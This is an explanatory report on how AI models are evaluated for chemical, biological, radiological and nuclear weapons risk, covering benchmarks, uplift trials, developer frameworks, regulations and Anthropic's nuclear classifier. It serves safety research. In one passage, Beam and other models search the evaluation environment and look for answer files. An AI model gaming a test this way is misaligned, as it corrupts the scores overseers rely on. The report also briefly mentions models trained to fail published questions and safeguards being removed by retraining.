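By 2026, developers' reports included a wider group of biology tests, most of them from SecureBio. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with organisms that biosecurity specialists worry about, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine laboratory skills. Both use the VCT's select-all format. The free-form questions in World-Class Biology cover research scenarios and require rare specialist knowledge.

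Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has some of the newest results. The company tested its model Beam and 12 others, all of them open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. It ran each biology test three times and averaged the results. The comparison excludes the closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so these figures don't show the best that any model can do.

The table combines these results with those from Meta and Amazon. A dash means that the named source gives no human score.

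| Test | Format | Items | Human reference | Recent scores | Source of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | One of four options | 1,273 | – | 78.1% to 86.4% | Meta |
| WMDP chemistry | One of four options | 408 | – | 58.6% to 78.2% | Reflection AI |
| ProtocolQA | Multiple choice | 108 | – | 49% for Nova 2.0 Lite | Krishna and colleagues |
| BioLP-bench | Free-form, find the error | 800 | – | 24% for Nova 2.0 Lite | Krishna and colleagues |
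| VCT, text-only part | Select all correct statements | 107 | 21.1% | Up to 56.4% | Reflection AI |
| HPCT | Select all correct statements | 100 | 31% | 48.3% to 61% | Reflection AI |
| MBCT | Select all correct statements | 200 | 33% | 43.2% to 59.3% | Reflection AI |
| World-Class Biology | Free-form | 96 | 14% | Up to 47.9% | Reflection AI |
| ABC-Bench, design task | Multi-step computer work | 10 | – | Up to 100% | Reflection AI |

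On HPCT and MBCT, every model that Reflection AI tested did better than the human experts, though the experts answered only questions in their own specialities, while the models answered all of them. The human reference score is just above the median expert score for HPCT and MBCT, and just above the mean for World-Class Biology.

Small differences between models mean little on tests this short. Beam had the highest HPCT score, 61%, but the top five models were within one point of each other. Meta's margins of error for the same test are around eight points.

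ABC-Bench, a set of tests for biology agents, includes a design task in which an agent uses ordinary software to plan how to divide up a DNA sequence. Three of the 13 models succeeded on every attempt, and 11 solved all ten items at least once, so the task can no longer distinguish the stronger models. Ten items are also too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. Models have more room to improve on a second task, which concerns the checks that DNA suppliers carry out. The best average score on that task was 46.2%.

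Scores on WMDP biology also appear close to their practical limit. GPT-4 scored 81.6% in 2024, and the best of the four models in Meta's 2026 report scored 86.4%. Some of those four date from 2025, so newer models may do better. The limit is probably below 100%, because large question sets usually contain a few ambiguous questions and errors in the answer key.

Models have more room to improve on the chemistry part, but their scores depend on how the tester runs it. Reflection AI checked which of the four answer letters each model gave the highest probability, without letting it reason first. Meta let models write long answers. The same model could get different scores under these two methods.

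BioLP-bench leaves the most room for improvement. None of the four models in Meta's report scored above 25% on it. All four also scored below human experts on ProtocolQA, a part of LAB-Bench, though access to tools can change such results a lot. On another part of LAB-Bench, which tests finding facts in scientific papers, models did far better when they could search a collection of those papers.

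The newer tests are also less open. Li and colleagues published WMDP partly because they thought private tests held back research on reducing the risk. Meta classes VCT, MBCT and HPCT as private. Restricting access makes answers less likely to end up in training data and lets test writers include more sensitive subjects, but it also prevents outsiders from checking for flaws such as the long correct answers in WMDP.

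### Why biology has more tests than chemistry

Chemistry has far fewer tests than biology. Meta's report lists ten biology tests, counting each part of LAB-Bench separately, and one chemistry test, WMDP-Chem. Reflection AI used four biology knowledge tests, two agent tasks, a refusal test and a study with human participants, but its only benchmark for chemical weapons was WMDP-Chem. BioSecBench-Refusal covers only biology.

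Amazon's set of 105 chemicals, which a model has to recognise from images of their structures, is one of the few additions in chemistry. Krishna and colleagues use it to test whether the model answers safe questions correctly and refuses dangerous ones. The score therefore combines knowledge with willingness to help, so the set can't replace a proper knowledge test.

Fear of a pandemic is the most likely reason that biology has more tests than chemistry. A disease that spreads could harm people far from where it was released, while the harm from a chemical weapon is limited by how much of it there is. WMDP's threat model suggests that its biology section concentrates on potential pandemic agents for this reason. Meta also says that its tests for chemical and biological risk focus on biological agents. If the worst outcomes are biological, it makes sense to test biology first, but that doesn't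 justify leaving chemistry with a single public test from 2024.

Expert networks probably also matter. SecureBio contributed to WMDP and created or helped create all the newer biology tests in the table. It already has specialists who can write and check questions, so each new test is easier to produce than the last. None of the developers' reports mentions a chemistry organisation with a similar role.

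Funding is harder to assess because these sources don't compare what the two fields receive. WMDP's costs suggest that money is not the main obstacle to writing simple questions. Its 4,157 questions cost an average of just over $48 each, so another 1,000 on chemistry might cost around $50,000. Tests of practical skill would cost more, and it may be hard to find chemists with the right experience who are free to discuss it.

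Hazardous chemistry also overlaps heavily with ordinary chemistry. Li and colleagues left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments because they were unsure whether the safety benefit would justify the possible damage to a model's general abilities. But in biology, they thought they could identify some knowledge mainly useful for attacks, such as details of past weapons programmes.

This overlap is a better reason not to erase chemical knowledge than not to measure it. Li and colleagues still considered the chemistry questions useful for measurement. They also wrote more questions on cybersecurity than on biology and chemistry combined, although they acknowledged that most cybersecurity knowledge serves both attackers and defenders. But the overlap makes a chemistry score harder to interpret, because a high score may only mean that the model is good at chemistry.

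### What the scores say about real weapons work

Critics of these tests argue that written answers are weak evidence of whether someone could make a weapon. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. It also takes materials, equipment and time. Even if a model correctly identifies why an experiment failed, its user may be unable to carry out the experiment.

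Li and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They replied that equipment and materials may become easier to get as laboratories automate and outsource more work, and that some knowledge helps people overcome those obstacles. They also argued that knowledge of a more dangerous threat raises the expected harm even if most attempts fail. These points are reasonable, but they show only that knowledge matters, not how much a given score matters.

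The best direct evidence comes from a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one, with 77 people, could also use language models. These were leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, chosen for their strong results on biology benchmarks and used with their safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 people could not use language models.

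Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had five tasks, three of which together represented the core of making a virus in a laboratory. They received goals and safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The judges didn't know which group each participant was in.

Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had the internet alone (6.6%). Despite their benchmark scores, the language models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. Hong and colleagues also found that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. During the study, people with the models came to think less of them, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

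Records of the conversations suggest why. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often supplied wrong sequences and materials for a DNA assembly task. Participants with models asked for their first materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. A novice is unlikely to notice such errors, and a benchmark that grades the model's answers doesn't test whether a person can spot them.

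The trial had too few successes, nine in total, to rule out that the models made a difference. The completion rate with models could plausibly have been anything from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. More people succeeded at growing cells, 68.8% with models and 55.3% without, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was statistically significant.

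Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the group with models than in the group without them. An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers planned this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it is less convincing than the main result. Still, the models most likely helped a little, mainly in the early stages, and the trial can't rule out that they more than doubled the chance of success.

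Reflection AI ran a much smaller study of planning, with no laboratory work. Twenty people with no science background had five hours to write a plan for a hazardous project, half using Beam and half using a rival model, Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. Most Kimi users couldn't turn the model's knowledge into even a partly workable plan, although Kimi K3 had scored 50.5% on the text part of VCT, more than twice the experts' score. The study had no group without a model, so it can't measure uplift over a search engine. Amazon's study of nearly 800 people covered all four CBRN types, and its main finding concerned radiological weapons.

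All these studies involve novices, so they provide less evidence about people with training. A biologist with laboratory experience might lack only the specialist facts that VCT and HPCT cover, and might notice when a model was wrong. Scores on practical tests could predict uplift much better for this biologist than for a student who has never used the equipment. But the biologist could also find more of that information without a model.

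Knowledge tests can still serve as a quick first check. Li and colleagues suggested that a model scoring above some threshold on WMDP could go on to more thorough testing with biosecurity experts. This works only while some models score below the threshold. If the threshold were the human expert score on HPCT or MBCT, all 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison would exceed it, and the tests would no longer help decide which of them needed closer study.

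The trial's models are also more than a year old. In Meta's report, the highest score on the text part of VCT was 40.7%, from a model released in 2025. On a slightly different set of questions, several of the 2026 models that Reflection AI tested scored above 50%. Hong and colleagues' results don't show whether novices would benefit more from these newer models, and a trial in a chemistry laboratory might give different results. Reflection AI says it has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

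## What developers' frameworks and governments require from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on weapons knowledge before there was a public benchmark for it. In August 2022 it began recruiting outside experts to probe the model, which it released in March 2023. The experts covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Public safety datasets then held almost nothing on any of the four.

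The experts chose a set of questions and researched them with both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. GPT-4 made the research faster, in some cases by several hours with no loss of accuracy, because it could produce public information that is hard to find. It also gave vague, impractical or wrong answers, and its longer answers were more likely to contain errors. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough to produce a weapon, and that the model would be most useful to people without scientific training.

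This exercise came closer to measuring uplift than most later benchmarks do, since it compared the model with a search engine. But nobody can repeat it with a newer model, because OpenAI didn't publish the questions or say how many there were. It reported that more than 50 experts helped test GPT-4 on subjects that also included fairness, law and education, but it didn't say how many worked on weapons. The tests included items on all four types, but OpenAI didn't publish separate results for any of them.

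### Which weapons the frameworks name

Most leading developers have since published a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic (2023) published an early one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and has revised it many times. In a later version, Anthropic set thresholds for CBRN weapons, and in March 2025 it added one for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop them. By May 2026 Anthropic was revising a threshold for "novel chemical/biological weapons production", whose name omits radiological and nuclear weapons.

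OpenAI's list also became narrower. The test version of its Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one category. Of these, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only biological and chemical capabilities. The announcement, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, puts nuclear and radiological risks among the "research categories", for which the company was still developing threat models and tests.

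OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to satisfy Californian and European rules, again includes all four types. It sorts models into three tiers of CBRN risk. Tier 1 models add little to public information or give experts minor help. Tier 2 models give novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats. Tier 3 models enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or can produce a biological one without human intervention. A model that greatly helped a novice with a radiological weapon would fit none of these descriptions. OpenAI could still act on it, because the framework's general definition of systemic risk covers any single incident with more than 50 deaths.

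Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered only biosecurity in 2024, and the company extended it to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks in 2025. Amazon's and xAI's frameworks also name all four types. Meta's covers chemical and biological weapons, but its more severe scenario, in which a model helps highly skilled people to spread high-impact weapons, concerns only biological weapons.

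The frameworks also compare models with different baselines. OpenAI measures the help in Tier 2 against the tools available in 2021, while Amazon asks whether a model adds materially to what public tools and research already offer. Reflection AI rates a model's risk as "Limited" if the model doesn't materially expand the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. Meta judged its open-weight coding model, Code World Model, in a similar way.

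When new models are compared with other current models, all of them can pass if each is only slightly more capable than the last, even though the tenth may be far more dangerous than the first. OpenAI's fixed baseline prevents this, but OpenAI may eventually have to restrict models that add little to what anyone can already download.

### What the model reports test

A company may name a weapon type in its framework without testing for it. OpenAI's August 2025 report on GPT-5 and Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 both give results for several biology tests. Anthropic's report says the company ran no chemical tests of its own, to concentrate on biology. According to the report, a US government agency evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic doesn't publish the results.

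Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes multiple-choice tests in biology and chemistry, including WMDP, and mentions outside testers with expertise in CBRN risks. xAI tested Grok 4 on WMDP, the VCT and BioLP-bench the same year. All four companies have since released newer models, so their rows in the table describe their practice in 2025.

| Developer | Weapon types its framework names | Model report | Types that named tests cover | Instruments | Other CBRN testing, without scores |
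|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All four, but upper risk tiers only for biological and chemical | GPT-5, 2025 | Biological | Knowledge and troubleshooting tests | None mentioned for radiological or nuclear |
| Anthropic | All four in 2025; chemical and biological in the threshold revised in May 2026 | Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Biological | Knowledge tests, agent tasks, uplift trials | Nuclear and radiological, by a US agency |
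| Google DeepMind | All four | Gemini 2.5, 2025 | Biological, chemical | Knowledge tests | CBRN as a whole, by outside testers |
| Meta | Chemical, biological | Code World Model, 2026 | Biological, chemical | Knowledge and troubleshooting tests | None mentioned for radiological or nuclear |
| Amazon | All four | Nova 2.0 Lite, 2026 | Biological, chemical | Knowledge and troubleshooting tests, chemical images | All four, in an uplift study |
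| xAI | All four | Grok 4, 2025 | Biological, chemical | Knowledge and troubleshooting tests | None mentioned for radiological or nuclear |
| Reflection AI | Chemical, biological | Beam, 2026 | Biological, chemical | Knowledge tests, agent tasks, refusal test, planning study | None mentioned for radiological or nuclear |

All seven reports include a named biology test, and none gives a benchmark score for radiological or nuclear weapons. The last column is much weaker evidence than the two before it. Outsiders can look up a named test and argue about what a published score means, but if a company says only that somebody tested the model, they have to trust both the tester and the company's summary.

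### Amazon's CBRN chapter

Amazon's model reports have a chapter on the proliferation of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses the company's threshold if its expert-level, interactive instruction would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports using curated sets of prompts about all four kinds of threat. But the four automated tests it describes are the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, plus ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench, both about laboratory biology.

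Nova Premier scored 84% on WMDP biology, 66% on WMDP chemistry, 48% on ProtocolQA and 23% on BioLP-bench. It beat the previous model, Nova Pro, by two to three percentage points on the WMDP tests and by 13 to 14 on the other two. These results contain no information about nuclear weapons and hardly any about radiological ones.

The possible exception is a remark that the WMDP questions cover "radiochemical separations", among other subjects, but WMDP's own list of chemistry topics includes nothing radiochemical. Its headings are general knowledge, synthesis, sourcing, purification, analysis, deployment, ways around safeguards, and miscellaneous. One or two questions may touch on radioactive substances, but they would be a tiny part of the 408-question test, so the chemistry score would measure little knowledge of work with radioactive materials. Krishna and colleagues omit the phrase when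 they describe the same questions in the later report on Nova 2.0 Lite.

The expert testing of Nova Premier was narrower still. Nemesys Insights, an outside company, selected 120 prompts, 60 on synthetic biology and 60 on microbiology and delivery systems, and left out any question that appeared word for word in WMDP. Three specialists scored each reply in a blind assessment. The model refused 17% of the prompts, partly deflected another 18% and answered the remaining 78 prompts directly. The experts had marked 44 of those 78 as prompts it should definitely not answer. Krishna and colleagues report this as a 61% failure rate, which is consistent with a total of 72 such prompts.

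The direct answers scored 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability that is necessary, but not sufficient, for crossing the threshold for biological threats. Amazon then declared the model safe for public release. That may well have been right, since crossing the threshold requires much more than accurate answers, but Nemesys's conclusion covered only one of the threshold's four weapon types.

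Amazon added the VCT and the set of chemical images to its automated tests for Nova 2.0 Lite. Its evidence on radiological and nuclear weapons came from a separate uplift study, also by Nemesys. Krishna and colleagues report conclusions from that study but no scores.

In its report on Beam, Reflection AI gives separate ratings under the headings "Biological Weapons" and "Chemical Weapons". Readers can therefore see that the ratings don't cover nuclear or radiological weapons, and that the chemical rating depends much more heavily on a single knowledge test. For biology, Reflection AI also used BioTIER, a refusal test with 398 prompts that a model should refuse and 144 that it should answer. Beam refused 64.6% of the first group and answered 97.2% of the second. The chemical chapter has no equivalent refusal test.

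### What the public rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models and names four risks that developers have to assess, including CBRN attacks or accidents. OpenAI's own framework defines this risk in almost the same way. The Code calls for state-of-the-art evaluations and suggests methods such as question sets, red teaming, uplift studies and proxy tests for classified material. It doesn't prescribe a particular test or require a separate result for each weapon type.

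American rules are similar in this respect. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, which include expert-level help with creating or releasing any of the four weapon types, but it lets developers choose the tests. The US standards agency NIST lists "CBRN information or capabilities" first among the 12 risks in its 2024 profile for generative AI. The voluntary profile advises developers to draw up a plan for periodic CBRN testing before they build highly capable models, but it leaves the contents of that plan to them.

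China's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services*, issued by a national standards committee in 2024, is far more specific about testing. It requires providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. Providers also need at least 500 questions that the service should refuse, of which it must refuse at least 95%, and at least 500 that it should answer, of which it may refuse no more than 5%.

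The 31 risks include subversion, terrorism, discrimination and commercial violations, but no weapon type. The document mentions biological and chemical weapons only in a general passage about longer-term dangers that providers should pay attention to. A provider could file weapons questions under national security or terrorism, but passing the test would show little about how its service handles them. If 10 of the 500 questions to be refused concerned weapons of mass destruction, a service that answered all ten and refused the rest would still pass, with a refusal rate of 98%.

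China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, warns that people could gain knowledge and capabilities related to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It omits radiological weapons and includes missiles, which the older disarmament definitions treat as delivery systems. The framework is guidance and has no pass mark.

So the rules that name all four weapon types let developers choose the test, while the one that sets numerical pass marks has no weapons category. There is a good argument for leaving the choice open. If a law had required WMDP in 2024, companies would now be reporting biology scores that barely distinguish one strong model from another. But a rule could still require companies to state, for each weapon type, whether they tested it, what kind of test they used and how many items it had. Companies could then no longer use the term "CBRN" to imply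 that they had tested all four types when they had not.

### STREAM and the quality of reporting

In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for how companies report their tests. They argued that model reports often leave out details that outsiders need to judge whether a test was rigorous. They developed the standard with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society, and limited it at first to chemical and biological benchmarks. It covers how a test relates to a real threat, how its makers built and scored it, how the testers drew out the model's full ability, how well the model and people did on the test, and how the results affected the company's decision.

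The Nova Premier report has the sort of gap they had in mind. Krishna and colleagues give the size and format of each benchmark and the model's scores, but they don't give human scores on the four tests or say what score would have counted against releasing the model. Without that information, it's hard to tell whether 23% on BioLP-bench is reassuring.

Meta explains its methods more fully. It lists the settings for each model, tried several system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and reported the best result, with margins of error for the biology and chemistry tests. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove its safeguards or improve its harmful skills, but Meta says it didn't test for this. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That reasonably describes many users, but a single expert could publish a retrained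 copy for others to use.

The 2025 version of the STREAM reporting standard applies only to chemical and biological tests, so a company could follow it fully without mentioning nuclear or radiological weapons.

### Private tests and public ones

The main argument for private tests is security. Meta divides its biology and chemistry tests into public tests, private tests of knowledge with both harmful and legitimate uses, and private "high risk" tests. The high-risk tests correspond directly to work with harmful agents, or to deliberate stand-ins for that work. Builders of public tests have to remove questions this close to the danger, as WMDP did, so a private test can measure what people are worried about with fewer assumptions.

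Another argument is that the answers to public tests leak into training data. OpenAI checked GPT-4 for this on ordinary academic exams by searching the training data for three random 50-character strings from each question. It found overlap for none of the questions on the American bar exam, 39% of those on the law school admission test and all of those on one writing exam. Removing the overlapping questions changed most scores very little, though the law school score rose from 161 to 167 for the version of GPT-4 without image input. The method misses reworded questions, so the true overlap may have been greater.

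Leakage also has an unusual effect on weapons tests, because a high score is a sign of danger. A model that has memorised the answers looks more dangerous than it is, and a developer who believes the score will be too careful. It is more worrying that a model trained to refuse or fail the published questions would look safer than it was, an error MLCommons tries to prevent by keeping its prompts hidden.

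When developers test agents, they also have to keep answers and details of the evaluation out of the test environment. When Reflection AI reviewed its biology agent tasks, it found that Beam and some other models had searched the environment for information about the evaluation, and that Beam had looked for files that might contain expected answers. The models found nothing useful, but an answer key left in the environment would have made the scores meaningless.

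Outsiders can check public tests for flaws. O'Brien and colleagues needed the WMDP questions to discover that choosing the longest answer beats chance on that test. Nobody outside Meta can look for a similar flaw in the two biology tests that Meta wrote for itself. Public tests also make companies easier to compare, as long as everyone runs them the same way.

Some tests already fall between the two. SecureBio keeps most of the VCT's questions out of public view but lets developers run it, so Amazon, Meta and Reflection AI can all report scores. Reflection AI's score isn't interchangeable with a score on the full test, because the company used only the 107 questions without images, out of 279 in total.

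Much of the dispute is about withholding test questions and answers, but companies also withhold results, and the security argument for that is weaker. The strongest argument is that attackers could use published scores to choose a model. In biology, this evidently doesn't stop developers. Reflection AI ranked 13 freely downloadable models by their knowledge of laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. Governments may have stronger reasons for secrecy about nuclear weapons, where even the subject of a question could be classified. A company could still say who tested its model, roughly how many questions they asked, and whether it changed anything as a result.

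## Nuclear and radiological weapons: why tests are few, and what the 2026 evidence shows

None of the seven developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 gives a benchmark score for radiological or nuclear weapons. The two main explanations, that the knowledge is secret and that the materials are hard to get, are much stronger for nuclear weapons than for radiological ones. In a large 2026 study of all four weapon types, Amazon found the clearest sign of danger in the radiological part.

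### Why OpenAI stopped tracking these weapons

In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from its tracked categories to its research categories, and it has published its reasons. It measures tracked capabilities in every major release and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. For research categories, it commits only to developing its threat models, working on ways to measure the risk, and sharing summaries where feasible.

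OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI doesn't say which of these the nuclear and radiological category fails, but its reasons for not tracking it mostly concern measurement. It argues that making a working nuclear weapon requires extensive, classified expertise, as well as specialised equipment and fissile material. For these reasons, it says, nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context".

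All of this is about nuclear weapons. On radiological weapons, OpenAI says only that the risks are "related but distinct" and that its nuclear work informs its work on them. It gives nuclear research priority because it expects nuclear risks to be much more severe, but that doesn't explain why radiological weapons can't be tested.

Many radiological attacks would probably fall short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But OpenAI doesn't make this argument, and the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May has a much lower bar of 50 deaths. In that framework, OpenAI again presents its reasons as applying to "nuclear and radiological threats" but gives only the ones about nuclear weapons.

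The change affected capability tests more than refusal tests. OpenAI says it still builds safeguards against high-risk questions about weapons and checks how well its models refuse them. The categories may change again. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### Secrecy

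US law makes nuclear weapons design information secret because of its subject, no matter who produced it. A private researcher who worked out a design detail without seeing a government document could therefore hold classified information, although the courts have never settled how broadly this principle applies.

Classification is a serious obstacle to a knowledge test. Question writers need a security clearance to be sure that the answer key is right, but a clearance would bar them from publishing it. Lawyers checked WMDP's questions against export controls, but that review couldn't have made a classified answer publishable.

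Proxy questions would solve only part of the problem, because a high score on reactor physics from university textbooks might just mean that the model is good at physics. Validating the proxy would require comparing it with questions on the real subject, as WMDP did with the biology questions it withheld. A government laboratory could run both sets and publish only how closely the scores agreed.

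Secrecy is a much weaker reason to leave nuclear weapons out of a refusal benchmark, because people without classified knowledge can write requests for help without revealing anything classified. ALERT and FORTRESS already contain such requests, and AILuminate names both nuclear and radiological weapons in its weapons category.

The secrecy argument is even weaker for radiological weapons, which involve no nuclear explosion and so have no warhead design to protect. Universities openly teach much of the relevant science in fields such as health physics, the study of how to protect people from radiation. Some details are surely sensitive, and a test builder would need to withhold them, but the same is true in biology, which has the most tests.

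### Materials

The history of arms control gives good support to the materials argument, which is that knowledge matters little to someone who can't get fissile material. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) attributes much of the success in detecting secret programmes to the difficulty of acquiring this material and the visibility of the large plants that produce it. Final assembly is harder to observe because it can take place in small laboratories, so inspectors have long concentrated on the material.

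Allison and Herzog don't think that this protection is permanent. They argue that language models may replace some of the skilled people a weapons programme needs, including people who produce the material. To explore this, they give would-be proliferators a score for their ability to hide, *P*, and the rest of the world a score for its ability to detect them, *D*. The balance between the two is

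RAI = *P* − *D*,

where RAI stands for "relative advantage index". They start with *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, so the index begins at −30, in favour of detection. In their simulations, *P* grows along a smooth curve driven by commercial AI, while *D* improves in occasional jumps after crises. They chose the starting values to reflect a general view that detection is ahead, and they say the model is not meant to predict anything. It also concerns states, whereas most developers' thresholds are about individuals or small groups, who have far fewer resources.

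Even if material remains the main obstacle, knowledge affects the risk. Suppose a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of obtaining enough material and, if it does, a 10% chance of building a working weapon. Its overall chance is 1 in 10,000. If a model's help raises the 10% to 50%, the overall chance becomes 1 in 2,000, which is still small but five times as high. The difficulty of obtaining material is therefore a reason to give nuclear weapons lower priority in safety tests, but one weapon could kill so many people that the tests should still cover them.

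OpenAI's argument is weaker for radiological weapons, because they don't need fissile material and its points about ballistics don't apply to them. Radioactive materials are regulated and dangerous to handle, but they have many medical and industrial uses, so far more organisations hold them than hold fissile material.

### The supply of experts

A shortage of experts is a plausible third reason, although OpenAI doesn't mention it. The best evidence is the staffing of Amazon's study. Gupta and colleagues recruited 12 technical experts in chemistry, 12 in biology, 11 in radiological weapons and 11 in nuclear weapons, and say that the last two groups were largely the same people. They also recruited 32 operational experts in subjects such as terrorism and law enforcement. They give a total of 67 experts, which matches the group sizes if the radiological and nuclear experts are counted once.

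If the same 11 people did both jobs and every plan got two technical reviews, each of them would have graded about 62 plans on average, compared with about 30 for each chemist or biologist. So experts were somewhat scarcer in these fields, but Amazon still found enough to grade more than 300 plans. A benchmark with 50 requests about each type of weapon would need much less of the experts' time.

The overlap between the two groups may also explain why ALERT and FORTRESS report radiological and nuclear weapons together, since a joint category is convenient if one specialist can write both sets of requests.

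### Anthropic's classifier for nuclear content

Anthropic dealt with the secrecy problem by working with people with security clearances. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models since April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the testing began with Claude 3 Sonnet, and that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top-secret environment.

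After a year of these tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level it could share with the company. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, which it announced in August 2025.

The test data had to be artificial because the NNSA couldn't share classified material and Anthropic didn't want to share users' conversations. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate more than 300 new ones (FedScoop, *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

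In this test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%. Anthropic doesn't give the mix of prompts, but these figures imply one. If a share *h* of the prompts was harmful, the only errors were the 5.2% of them that the classifier missed, so

0.052 × *h* = 1 − 0.962 = 0.038,

which makes *h* about 73%. With 300 prompts, that would be about 220 harmful ones, 11 of which the classifier missed, and only about 80 harmless ones.

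Zero false alarms in 80 harmless nuclear conversations does not rule out a false-alarm rate high enough to matter in real use. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of such conversations would still flag none of 80 about one time in five. In real use, harmless conversations presumably far outnumber harmful ones. If there were 10,000 harmless nuclear conversations for every 10 harmful ones, that classifier would raise 200 false alarms for nine or ten correct detections.

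The test may also have been too easy. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts to both train and test the classifier. If the two sets were similar, the classifier would score higher on the test than on real users' questions. Anthropic acknowledges that real traffic was more complicated than the test data. When the Middle East was in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about current events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless.

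Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experiment. It says the classifier caught test prompts from its own red teamers, who didn't know it was running, but it hasn't given detection or false-alarm rates for real conversations. Anthropic describes the classifier only as a detector of nuclear weapons development and reports no result for radiological weapons.

Despite these gaps, the project weakens the case for publishing nothing about nuclear tests. The NNSA shared useful knowledge without declassifying it, and Anthropic published a score without revealing the prompts. Other developers could likewise report refusal rates on a secret set of nuclear requests. Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other companies could build similar classifiers with the NNSA.

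### How Amazon's uplift study worked

Amazon's July 2026 study, by Gupta and colleagues at the company and its contractor Nemesys Insights, is the most detailed public evidence on radiological and nuclear uplift. It lists ten earlier uplift studies and expert assessments, nine of which were only or mainly about biology. The tenth, by Anthropic in 2024, mixed all the CBRN types, had 30 participants and found no significant uplift.

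Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people and screened the roughly 2,000 who registered. They report 527 final participants, but their group sizes add up to 531. Neither number matches the nearly 800 people in Amazon's report on Nova 2.0 Lite, if that refers to the same study.

The participants were meant to have some relevant education but no real expertise. Those in the chemical, biological and radiological parts had taken at least one college course in a related subject but had not completed a degree in it. The nuclear part had no minimum requirement, because Gupta and colleagues thought introductory courses teach little about weapons design.

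Each person wrote a plan for a hypothetical attack or, in the nuclear part, a smuggling operation. Within each weapon type, there were three groups:

- The control group planned for one day with an ordinary search engine and no model.
- The treatment group planned for one day with the model.
- The crossover group planned without the model on the first day, then revised its plans with the model on the second.

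This design can measure two kinds of improvement. Gupta and colleagues call it "generative uplift" if people who wrote plans from scratch with the model did better than people who wrote them without it, and "revisionist uplift" if the crossover group's revised plans were better than its original ones.

Two technical experts and two operational experts graded each plan, and more experts joined when the first ones disagreed too much. The technical experts rated the accuracy and completeness of each stage, and both groups estimated the chances of success. The experts were not told which plans had involved the model, and staff removed remarks that gave this away, although some experts may still have recognised a model's writing style.

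To count as material uplift, an improvement on a measure had to be statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple comparisons, and equal at least 10% of the scale (10 percentage points for an estimated probability, or one point on a scale from 0 to 10). It had to meet both conditions in both comparisons. Only one measure had to qualify for the result to count as material uplift.

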